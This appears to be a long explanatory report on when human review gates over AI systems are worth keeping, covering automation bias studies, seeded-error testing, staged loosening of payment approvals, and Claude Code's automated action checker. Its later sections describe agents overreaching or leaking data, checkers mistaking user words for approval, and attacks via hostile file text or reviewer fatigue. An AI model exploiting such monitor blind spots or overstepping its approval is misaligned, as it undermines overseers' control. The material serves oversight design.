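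People outside the system helped find the error, which its consistency had not helped anyone do. The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government still kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, according to the library summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero all debts that relied on averaging.

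In the report's preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". Her report also found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Those failures went well beyond a faulty calculation. The case shows how much harm a single consistent error can do, but because no language model was involved, it can't show how often AI systems make such errors.

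As in Michigan, human review would have helped only if staff had looked for evidence beyond the average.

### Where agreement is useful

Consistency checks can help a company choose a model. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 models that compare pairs of answers. They checked whether a model changed its preference when the two answers swapped places, and whether its preferences formed a consistent order, so that a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C.

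The models that did well on these checks also tended to do well on two tests with human-labelled answers, with rank correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. This is the strongest evidence for consistency checks, because it suggests that a company could screen models before paying anyone to label a test set. Even the two best models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

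The result doesn't conflict with Ding's, because Feng and colleagues compared different models, while Ding compared answers from the same model. A weak model will often be both erratic and inaccurate, so a consistency check may reliably identify the better of two models. But a gate has to deal with individual answers, and the same check may not identify which of those are wrong.

Agreement between runs can also be used to reduce computation. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops querying a model once its answers settle needed 60% fewer runs on average, with no loss of accuracy.

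For a department with limited review time, disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. When two models label a message differently, at least one label must be wrong. If the models are equally accurate overall, each must be wrong in at least half of the cases where they disagree.

Suppose two equally accurate models disagree on 400 of the department's 10,000 monthly messages. Then at least 200 of the labels from the model in use are wrong. At the earlier figures of $1 per review, $4 per error and a catch rate of 0.8, reviewing the 400 messages costs $400 and prevents at least $640 in losses. Reviewing all 10,000 would lose money, so the clerks can use the disagreements to choose which messages to review.

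These cases should go to a person, or at least to a model with a proven record on them. In Ding's science test, sending the uncertain questions to the full-size GPT-4.1 gave worse results than using GPT-4.1 mini for every question.

Webb (2026), in *Classification & Coding Workflows*, describes a real system of this kind. It sorted 6,954 questions from US government surveys into 152 categories, using two models from different companies. The system handled each question in one of three ways:

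- **Both models chose the same category (68.5%).** The system accepted the label automatically.
- **Both were highly confident but chose different topics (11.8%).** It kept both labels.
- **They disagreed and at least one was unsure (19.7%).** A stronger model decided.

The models couldn't settle about 38 questions, which went to human experts. The classification took around two hours and cost about $15 in model fees, compared with months of work by hand.

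This is a sensible use of agreement because the stakes were low. A wrong topic mostly led to extra comparisons later, and experts still reviewed the proposed matches between surveys. But Webb reports only how often the models agreed and doesn't compare their labels with correct ones, so readers can't tell how many of the roughly 4,760 automatically accepted labels were wrong. A random audit of 300 would have given a good estimate.

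Without such an audit, a system that sends people only the cases where its models disagree can look more accurate than it is. If two models both mislabel a message containing a supplier's new bank details as "invoice", no clerk sees it. At the end of the year, the review records contain hundreds of errors, all from disagreements, because nobody checked the cases where the models agreed.

### What this means for removing a gate

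Consistency checks can put a lower bound on an error rate, but not an upper bound. If two models disagree on 4% of labels, their average error rate must be at least 2%. If they never disagree, that rate could be anything from zero to 100%. Gorbett and colleagues prove a version of this for claims and their opposites. When both models accept a claim and reject its opposite, the record looks the same whichever is true.

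To remove a gate under the cost rule, a department needs an upper limit on the error rate. For the supplier payments in the earlier example, the gate stops being worthwhile only when fewer than about 0.07% of proposals are wrong. A thousand runs with identical results can't show that the error rate is that low, because an error repeated in every run would also produce identical results.

Agreement among the models lowers the odds of an error, but perhaps not by enough to make the gate unnecessary. In Kohli's test, the panel's error rate was 28% overall and 9.1% when all the models agreed, about a third as high. If agreement had the same effect on the department's payments, their error rate would fall from 0.5% to about 0.16%. If reviewers caught 60% of those errors, each review would still prevent about $11.70 in losses at a cost of $5.

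With a catch rate of 13.6%, however, each review would prevent only about $2.65 in losses, and the gate would lose money. So agreement could make the gate not worth keeping if it really did cut errors to a third. But Kohli could measure that effect only because the test had known correct answers. The department would have to check a sample of its own agreed payments against ground truth, and the results would then be the reason to remove the gate.

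None of this proves that every gate should stay. Labels on ordinary mail don't need human review, whether or not two models agree on them. People aren't a perfect standard either. On Feng and colleagues' hardest comparisons, human judges contradicted themselves in about a third of cases when they saw the same two answers in a different order.

Reviewers can also share a mistake, as Citibank's approvers did. A clerk has no reason to object if the payment screen shows only "€4.80, packaging supplier", but can stop the payment in seconds if it also shows the purchase order for €4,800.

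## Designing a review that catches errors

A review gate is worth little if the reviewer approves everything, as people often do when they face a stream of similar requests. If clerks caught as few errors as the testers in Anthropic's coding study, the department's payment gate would barely cover its cost.

### What 1,053 paid testers approved

Anthropic ran the study before it replaced most approval prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an automated check by default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it ran nothing harmful, and the vendor recorded each answer.

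The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the check let through, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6% and still let 110 commands through.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed equally well early and late. The testers' decline is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people and don't show that any individual tired.

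Anthropic sells the product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, but only a very large bias in the set-up could explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Behaviour outside the test is similar. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 62% of users have bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

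### Fewer gates at larger decisions

Claude Code also asks users to approve plans, and they reject 39% of those, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A plan describes the whole job, while a permission request shows one step of it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that to judge that step properly, the user has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan and earlier actions.

This suggests asking people fewer, broader questions. Suppose a clerk in the purchasing department separately approved each invoice's label, extracted amount, match with the order and payment date. The department's 400 monthly payments would need 1,600 approvals. If one screen showed all four items, 400 approvals would be enough, and the clerk could see whether the details fit together.

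The rejection rates don't prove that people review plans better, though. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they caught an error. Plans may also be bad more often than commands. If 3% of commands were bad and users rejected exactly those, a 3% rejection rate would be perfect. Anthropic planted dangerous commands but reports no similar test with bad plans, so the share of bad plans that users stop is unknown.

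A larger gate can also come too early or too late. A manager who approves the plan "pay all invoices due this week" hasn't seen that one of them has the wrong account number. Asking only at the end, which *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes as the dominant practice in current agents, suits a draft report but is too late for a payment. The department therefore needs its one gate just before the commit step, with software checking the smaller steps.

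### How far the coding results carry over

A clerk who checks payments has some advantages over Anthropic's testers. Checking payments is the clerk's own job, there are about 20 payments per working day instead of dozens or hundreds of prompts, and the clerk can compare each payment with an order and an invoice. But a payment to a fraudster's account can look like any other, whereas the testers' commands were visibly dangerous.

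Reviewers seem less prone to automation bias when they have a stake in the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that many experiments that found automation bias used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks. Three studies of experts doing tasks like their real work found much weaker effects. All four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

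But expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

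*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) probably describes the experiment closest to checking invoices. In it, 2,784 online workers saw tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. They caught 82% of misspelled figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could detect only by applying a written rule about which figures count.

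A clerk comparing €48,000 with an invoice for €4,800 may therefore do far better than 13.6%, but may do much worse when deciding whether a contract allows a surcharge. Errors were also common in the experiment, with four in the seven tables that counted, so the workers had more reason to look for them than a clerk who sees two wrong payments a month.

Reviewing a ranking resembles making a diagnosis because the reviewer has to weigh evidence and often can't look up the answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Doctors who received only unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the six scored 73.3%. The earlier hiring experiment, in which people followed biased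 recommendations up to 90% of the time, also suggests that rankings are hard to review well.

The automated check's 89% applies to dangerous commands and can't be assumed for payments or rankings either. A department would have to test any automatic check of those on its own errors.

### What has helped reviewers, and what hasn't

General training was not enough for the doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, offering some groups a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth didn't help, though a larger bonus might have done more. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

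Telling people to check carefully is unlikely to help much, because most already believe they do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the supplied checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

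They did more than run the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and they misread it in five of those. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example couldn't expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then have been zero.

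Reviewers need specific tests for likely errors. For a payment, "compare this account number with the one we paid last time" is more useful than "check the payment details".

Feedback also seems to help. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of the rise. The effect of seeing a failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so this result is tentative.

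A review can also include warnings about particular items. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious errors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light's colour came from the average rating of three other models, so it could stay green if all three shared the mistake. A warning based on comparing a payment with the purchase order would not depend on the models.

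### What the reviewer should see

The approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues compared four screens, including the short description and the full history discussed earlier. Twenty volunteers used each screen, for 120 forbidden and 120 legitimate requests in total.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
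| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's restriction and full history also added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with their combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. There was no further gain for violations that depended on several earlier steps, where both groups approved seven of 30.

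The fuller screen also made people reject more legitimate requests. If the same rates applied to the department's 400 payments, two of them wrong, the last screen would stop about 0.6 more wrong payments a month than the first. At $12,000 each, that would save about $7,400. The last screen would also delay 23 more correct payments and take about two extra hours. This tradeoff is clearly worthwhile for payments of this size, but might not be for $20 refunds.

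The agent's own account of its work is a poor basis for approval. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. One participant used the agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but the shopping cart contained only two.

A later version of the display showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A department should therefore measure how many errors clerks miss with a new screen before adopting it, even if they like it.

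For the packaging supplier's invoice, the payment screen should show:

- the original invoice, purchase order and delivery note;
- the exact supplier, account and amount that the release program will send;
- anything that has changed since the last payment to this supplier;
- any check that the software could not complete.

The reviewer should also see the action's effect stated in a sentence, such as "This pays €4,800 to an account added six days ago, with no record of a confirming phone call." Ordinary software should write that sentence from the database, because if the model writes it, hostile text in an invoice could influence the summary as well as the payment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks that use harmless-looking summaries or deliberately wear reviewers out.

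For a ranking, the screen should show the original bids above and below the cutoff, with a button to restore any dropped bid.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who form their own view first should be harder to sway, but the evidence is mixed. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a custom version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

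The AI working alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it usually helped. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show which order catches them better, though it does show that judging first is not a guaranteed fix.

In the trial, the doctor's answer also influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received the doctor's answer, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. If a clerk judges first, the model should not receive the clerk's answer, because its agreement would then be little evidence that the clerk is right.

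A short independent check is practical for payments. The clerk reads the invoice and types the amount and the last four digits of the account before seeing the proposed payment, and software compares the clerk's entries with the proposal. At 15 seconds per payment, this would add 100 minutes a month for all 400 payments. The department could begin with large payments and new accounts, then use seeded errors to test whether the extra step catches more mistakes.

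### Time, workload and authority to refuse

Clerks should review payments as they arrive. At five minutes per check, 400 payments a month take about 33 hours, or 100 minutes a day over 20 working days. If a clerk leaves a week's 100 payments until the Thursday run, they need more than eight hours to check them before the file goes out, and the checks will get shorter.

The department could start with 20-minute review sessions, which are long enough for four payments, and lengthen them if the catch rate doesn't fall. This limit comes from airport security. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, EU rules let screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little research shows how their performance changes over that period.

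The department also needs a daily maximum for each reviewer, perhaps 20 payments in this case. When more arrive, a manager should find another reviewer or delay the least urgent payments. Without a maximum, reviewers spend less time on each payment in a busy week, even though nobody decided that they should.

Refusing a payment should take no more effort than approving it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, some workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a wrong one, and they made fewer corrections than those who could just click "incorrect". They also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. But for payments, a missed error usually costs far more than a needless hold. A clerk should be able to press "hold" and give a one-line reason, and a colleague can then work out the correct amount.

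The clerk must be able to put a payment on hold without a manager's permission, even when the supplier is important or the payment is late. Managers shouldn't count holds against a clerk's productivity.

### When nobody responds

The Singapore Consensus says an agent should resume only after an explicit, recorded decision, so silence must never count as approval. But if the agent waits indefinitely, a supplier can go unpaid because one clerk is ill. AWS recommends setting a time limit and passing requests that exceed it to a second reviewer.

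In the department, a payment that arrives on Monday could go to a named deputy if the clerk hasn't answered by Tuesday afternoon. If neither has decided by noon on Thursday, the payment leaves that week's run and a manager receives a notice. The log should record when each person received and answered the request. For payments where delay does serious harm, such as wages, the manager should confirm before the deadline that the clerk and the deputy are both available.

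An unanswered shortlist needs the same treatment. The system shouldn't send rejection letters just because the buyer missed the date.

### Measuring the gate with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed in the review queue to measure the catch rate. Anthropic's dangerous commands were seeded errors, and airports project images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags for the same purpose. In the department, the test could work as follows:

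1. A manager who doesn't review payments copies genuine payment records and puts one known mistake in each.
2. The release program marks the copies so that it can never send them, even if a clerk approves them.
3. The copies enter the ordinary queue at random times and look like any other payment.
4. The manager counts a catch only if the clerk holds the payment because of the planted mistake.
5. The clerk learns the result the same day.

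Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted mistakes, but not when they will appear. Each mistake should have a clear right answer, such as a wrong account number rather than a "slightly high" price. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

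Suppose clerks catch 30 of 40 seeded errors. The catch rate is 75%, but 40 tests leave considerable uncertainty. If *d* is the observed catch rate, *n* the number of seeds and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives the 95% interval:

(*d* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If the clerks catch 30 of 40 seeded errors, the confidence interval for their catch rate is about 60% to 86%. The payment gate breaks even at 8.3%, so it is worth its cost even at the lower limit. If they caught only five of 40, the interval would be about 5% to 26%. That range includes the break-even rate, so the department would need to seed more errors to know whether the gate was worth its cost.

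The total can hide a serious weakness, because the 30 catches might be all 20 misread amounts and only 10 of the 20 changed bank accounts. The interval for the catch rate on changed accounts would then be 30% to 70%, and those are the errors a fraudster would choose. The manager should report each type of error separately and include the difficult types.

Results for individual clerks need even more caution. If four clerks share the 40 seeds equally and one catches eight of ten, the confidence interval for that clerk's catch rate runs from 49% to 94%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results until the sample is large enough and using a large library of representative items.

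Seeding also tends to raise the catch rate it is used to measure. Ten seeds a month would raise the share of wrong payments in the queue from 0.5% to about 2.9%, and people usually catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. If the department stopped seeding after a good result, the catch rate could fall. Continuing costs about $30 a month in review time, plus the manager's work.

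For a shortlist, the manager can move one of the top five bids to 20th place before the buyer sees the list, then check whether the buyer returns it to the shortlist. The manager restores the original order before anyone makes a decision. With one test in each of 12 tenders a year, the estimate of how often the buyer catches a misplaced bid will stay rough, but repeated misses would show that the buyer isn't looking below the cutoff.

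### Signs that a gate is failing

A near-total approval rate is, by itself, only weak evidence that a reviewer isn't checking. If 0.5% of payments are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them, and about one month in seven would have no wrong payments to stop. Seeded errors can distinguish that reviewer from one who approves everything.

Nobody can compare an invoice with an order in two seconds, so an approval that fast shows that the reviewer didn't compare them. Longer review times are harder to interpret. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but in Beck and colleagues' study, workers spent about 55 seconds on a table whether their answer was right or wrong. A compulsory delay before the "approve" button becomes active could therefore slow approvals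 without improving them.

| Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Approvals within seconds | Reduce the queue and require one specific comparison, such as typing the amount from the invoice |
| Near-total approval and few seeded errors caught | Redesign the screen, give feedback on each miss and test again |
| Fewer catches late in a session | Shorten sessions and rotate reviewers |
| One type of error keeps getting through | Show the record that would reveal it, or have software make the comparison |
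| Reviewers rarely open the source documents | Put the documents on the approval screen |
| Frequent use of "always approve" | Limit each standing approval to one supplier, account and maximum amount, with an expiry date |
| Many correct payments on hold | Clarify the criteria and remove false warnings |
| Requests expire without an answer | Name a deputy and lower the daily maximum |

Managers often respond to a missed error by adding a second approver. Two people who each catch 75% of errors would together catch about 94% if their misses were unrelated. But approvers can make the same mistake, as Citibank's did, so the second person should work from different evidence than the first.

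## When a gate can be loosened or removed

To decide whether the payment gate is still worth keeping, a department needs its clerks' catch rate, which it can measure with seeded errors. It also needs the AI system's error rate, because the gate costs more than it saves when fewer than about 0.07% of proposed payments are wrong. The department can measure the error rate while the gate stays in place.

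### What a shadow run has to measure

In a shadow run for payments, software would only mark each proposed payment "send" or "hold" under the new rules, and clerks would keep approving payments without seeing the marks. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for smaller companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in a first project. Shadow mode exposes missing data, fragile connections between systems, and corrections that employees make without anyone noticing. The guide still lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid.

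The clerks' approvals can't serve as ground truth. Suppose 0.1% of payments are wrong and the clerks catch 60% of those. Their records will show an error rate of 0.06%, which is below the break-even point, so the gate will look removable even though it is worth keeping. Many suppliers send a monthly statement listing the invoices they consider paid and unpaid, which is a better source because it can reveal errors that both the model and the clerk missed.

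The same problem affects rankings. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI can partly replace human reviewers of tenders, because a process combining AI and people had an inconsistency rate of 2.8%, below the preset limit of 5%. This is good evidence that the AI behaves much like another reviewer. But if the reviewers regularly undervalue a certain kind of bid, an AI that agrees with them will too.

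An ordinary year may include no attempted fraud, so the department also has to seed test attempts. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, calculates that a control that stops 59 of 59 seeded attempts stops at least 95% of such attempts, at 95% confidence. Without seeding, even if 1% of payments were unsafe, the department would need 7,211 payments, or 18 months of work, for a 95% chance of seeing 59 unsafe ones. But seeded attempts don't show how often real ones occur, or what fraudsters would try once they learned that nobody reviews small payments.

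### Why the payment test takes almost eleven months

The gate breaks even at an error rate of *c* / (*L* × *d*). By the rule of three, *n* payments without an error put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate. The number of error-free payments the department needs is therefore:

*n* = 3 × *L* × *d* / *c*

With the earlier figures of a $12,000 average loss, a 60% catch rate and $5 per review, this gives 3 × 12,000 × 0.6 / 5 = 4,320 payments, or 10.8 months at 400 payments a month.

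The number of error-free payments needed depends heavily on the catch rate. If the clerks caught only 13.6% of wrong payments, about 980 would be enough, which would take less than two and a half months. Before removing a weak gate on that basis, the department should check whether a better screen would raise the catch rate.

Even a system that gets only 0.01% of payments wrong has a 35% chance of making at least one error among the 4,320 and failing this test. After one error, the department would need about 6,830 payments in total, or 17 months, to reach the same conclusion. The department should fix the length of the test in advance, because a manager who checks the results every week and stops as soon as they look good no longer has 95% confidence.

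Running the same payments again doesn't shorten the wait before a gate can be loosened or removed. Eleven runs of one month's 400 payments produce 4,400 results but count as only 400 payments, because the model can repeat its mistakes in each run.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, prove that extra AI runs can't replace expert judgments of whether answers are right. They compare two situations in which the AI gives identical answers and an automatic checker gives those answers identical passing scores. The error rate is safely below the organisation's limit in one situation and just above it in the other. More AI runs would produce the same output in both, so only an expert who examines the answers can tell the situations apart. The number of expert judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the margin below the limit, so halving the margin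 requires about four times as many.

Cho and Sun also tested release rules on questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5%. Rules that released answers after consistently high checker scores either broke the limit or automated at most 1.30% of the questions. With enough expert judgments to set the rule, the workflow automated 24.17% of the questions on average and left the rest to people. About 1.20% of the released answers were wrong.

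A payment may be wrong even if nobody has complained yet. If suppliers can take 90 days to report a diverted payment, the department has to wait three months after the last payment in the test, which brings the total to almost 14 months. If only 80% of errors are ever reported, the department needs 5,400 payments with no reported error, which takes 13.5 months plus the three-month wait.

**Unequal losses.** The 4,320 payments also include both small losses and very large ones. The table divides the department's 400 monthly payments into three invented groups. The overall average loss is still $12,000, and each group is assumed to have the same catch rate and review cost.

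| Payment size | Payments a month | Average loss if wrong | Error-free payments needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 240 | $900 | 324 | 6 weeks |
| Medium | 120 | $7,000 | 2,520 | 21 months |
| Large | 40 | $93,600 | 33,696 | 70 years |

A combined test of 4,320 payments would include only 432 large ones. Even if reviewers found no errors among them, the error rate for large payments could be as high as 0.7%. At that rate, each $5 review would prevent about $390 in losses. The department should therefore expect to keep the gate on large payments indefinitely.

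For small payments, the gate is worthwhile only if more than 0.93% are wrong. A six-week test is probably too short to show that the error rate is below this level, because at the 0.5% rate assumed earlier, there is an 80% chance of finding at least one error among its 324 payments. If the department plans a longer test and finds five errors, it would need about 1,130 small payments, or almost five months, to show this.

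### Loosening the gate in stages

Two AI systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 cases, each requiring an answer to a question about a patient's medical record. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For the systems to qualify at a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, presumably because the review rule was better at picking out Sonnet 5's mistakes.

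Chatrath and colleagues choose the cheapest review rule on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on new cases. The new cases matter because a department that tries many rules may choose one that passed by luck. If it tested 20 unsafe rules independently, and each had a 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

Meta has loosened a gate on a large scale by letting some software changes go live without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. For one kind of AI-written change, each set of instructions to the AI must qualify separately by having a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reversals, few human rejections and a minimum number of completed changes.

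At Meta, changes made under instructions on an approved list can skip human review if a risk model places them in the safest half, while changes made under other instructions must be in the safest fifth. Meta also limits how many changes each set of instructions can make in a day. Approved changes wait before going live so that a person can still reject them, and Meta can pause any use that causes an incident. A person always reviews code that falls under financial reporting rules.

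RADAR has put more than 331,000 changes into use. Their incident rate is a fiftieth of the rate for other changes, but the system deliberately picks low-risk changes, so a large difference would be likely anyway. Meta also widened one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say safety didn't get worse, but they don't give separate incident rates for before and after the threshold was widened. The case supports loosening a gate in steps more than it supports any particular threshold.

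The purchasing department should move more slowly than Meta, because it can't reverse a payment as easily as a software change. It could proceed as follows:

1. Run the new rules in shadow mode until small payments pass the error-rate test and the rules hold all 59 seeded fraud attempts.
2. Release payments under $2,000 without approval if they match an order and go to an account that hasn't changed for 90 days, up to a total of $30,000 in each weekly run.
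3. Raise the weekly total to $60,000 after six months without a serious error.
4. Consider medium payments only after they pass their own test.

A clerk would still approve everything else, including payments to new suppliers and any amount that is unusual for that supplier.

The weekly total matters because a control that works at a low volume may not be enough at a higher one. In Srivastava's invented refund example, 1% of refunds are unsafe and each costs $200. At 300 refunds a day, the yearly loss with no control would be $219,000, below the company's limit of $300,000. At 1,644 a day, it would be $1.2 million, so a control would have to stop 75% of the unsafe refunds to keep the loss within the limit. Reviewers who can read 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they read would stop only 31%. A successful trial at 300 refunds a day would not have revealed this shortfall.

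The department should keep reviewing a random tenth of the small payments and draw the sample before the payments go out. That means reviewing 24 payments a month, at a cost of $120. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the sample would have a 71% chance of including a wrong payment within a month and 91% within two. It would probably miss a rise to 1%, so the department still needs the supplier statements.

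**Restoring the gate.** The department should write down the conditions for restoring the gate before any payment skips review. It could restore the gate after any fraudulent payment, any single loss above $5,000, two errors in the sample within three months, or a month in which nobody checked the sample. The release program should restore the gate automatically, so that a busy manager doesn't have to admit a mistake first. A manager can then investigate and decide whether to loosen it again.

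The department also needs people who can do the reviews. If the only experienced clerk has moved to another job, the software can hold 400 payments but nobody can check them properly. The random sample also keeps at least one clerk in practice.

### Changes that restart part of the test

As with message labels, a clean record applies only to the system and conditions that produced it. Cho and Sun's guarantee, for example, assumes that the AI and its checker stay the same after the test. A department may not be able to keep the same model for the eleven months its payment test takes, but it doesn't have to repeat the whole test after each change.

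| Change | Why old results may not apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt | It may make different mistakes | Old payments with known answers, seeded errors and a new shadow run |
| New group of suppliers | Their invoices may look different | Payments to those suppliers |
| New payment policy | A payment that was right may now be wrong | Payments the policy affects |
| Higher limit or volume | Losses grow, and reviewers may not keep up | Payments above the old limit, and the capacity for review |

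The old payments can be used to test a new model because it hasn't processed them before. Each one counts as one test, as long as nobody adjusted the new prompt to get those particular payments right. The shadow run can then be shorter, since it only has to cover what the old payments don't, such as new invoice layouts.

Srivastava also proposes that a failed control test cancel the credit from an earlier pass, and that test results expire after 180 days. The 180-day limit is a policy choice not based on data, but some expiry date makes sense because fraudsters change their methods even when the department changes nothing.

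### How an automated reviewer works

A department could also replace the clerk with a second AI system that approves or blocks each action. Coding agents provide the most evidence on this. Anthropic launched auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which fixed rules first let through harmless actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A separate model then checks the remaining actions in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model evaluates the same action again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

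The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions.

| Early-2026 test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
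| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless interruptions but lets through more dangerous actions. For payments, a department might send everything the first stage blocks to a clerk and accept more interruptions. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be from 9% to 30%.

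In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for approval. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A manager who tells an agent to pay the packaging supplier hasn't approved payment to a new bank account.

Anthropic has since strengthened the check. It reported that the miss rate on artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. The check now gets more information, such as whether code is going to a public site and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, stay blocked even if the user asks.

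According to Anthropic's user guide *permission modes*, auto mode is now the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The default checker has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the error rates from early 2026 are for an older version. By default, the checker blocks software releases to live systems. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

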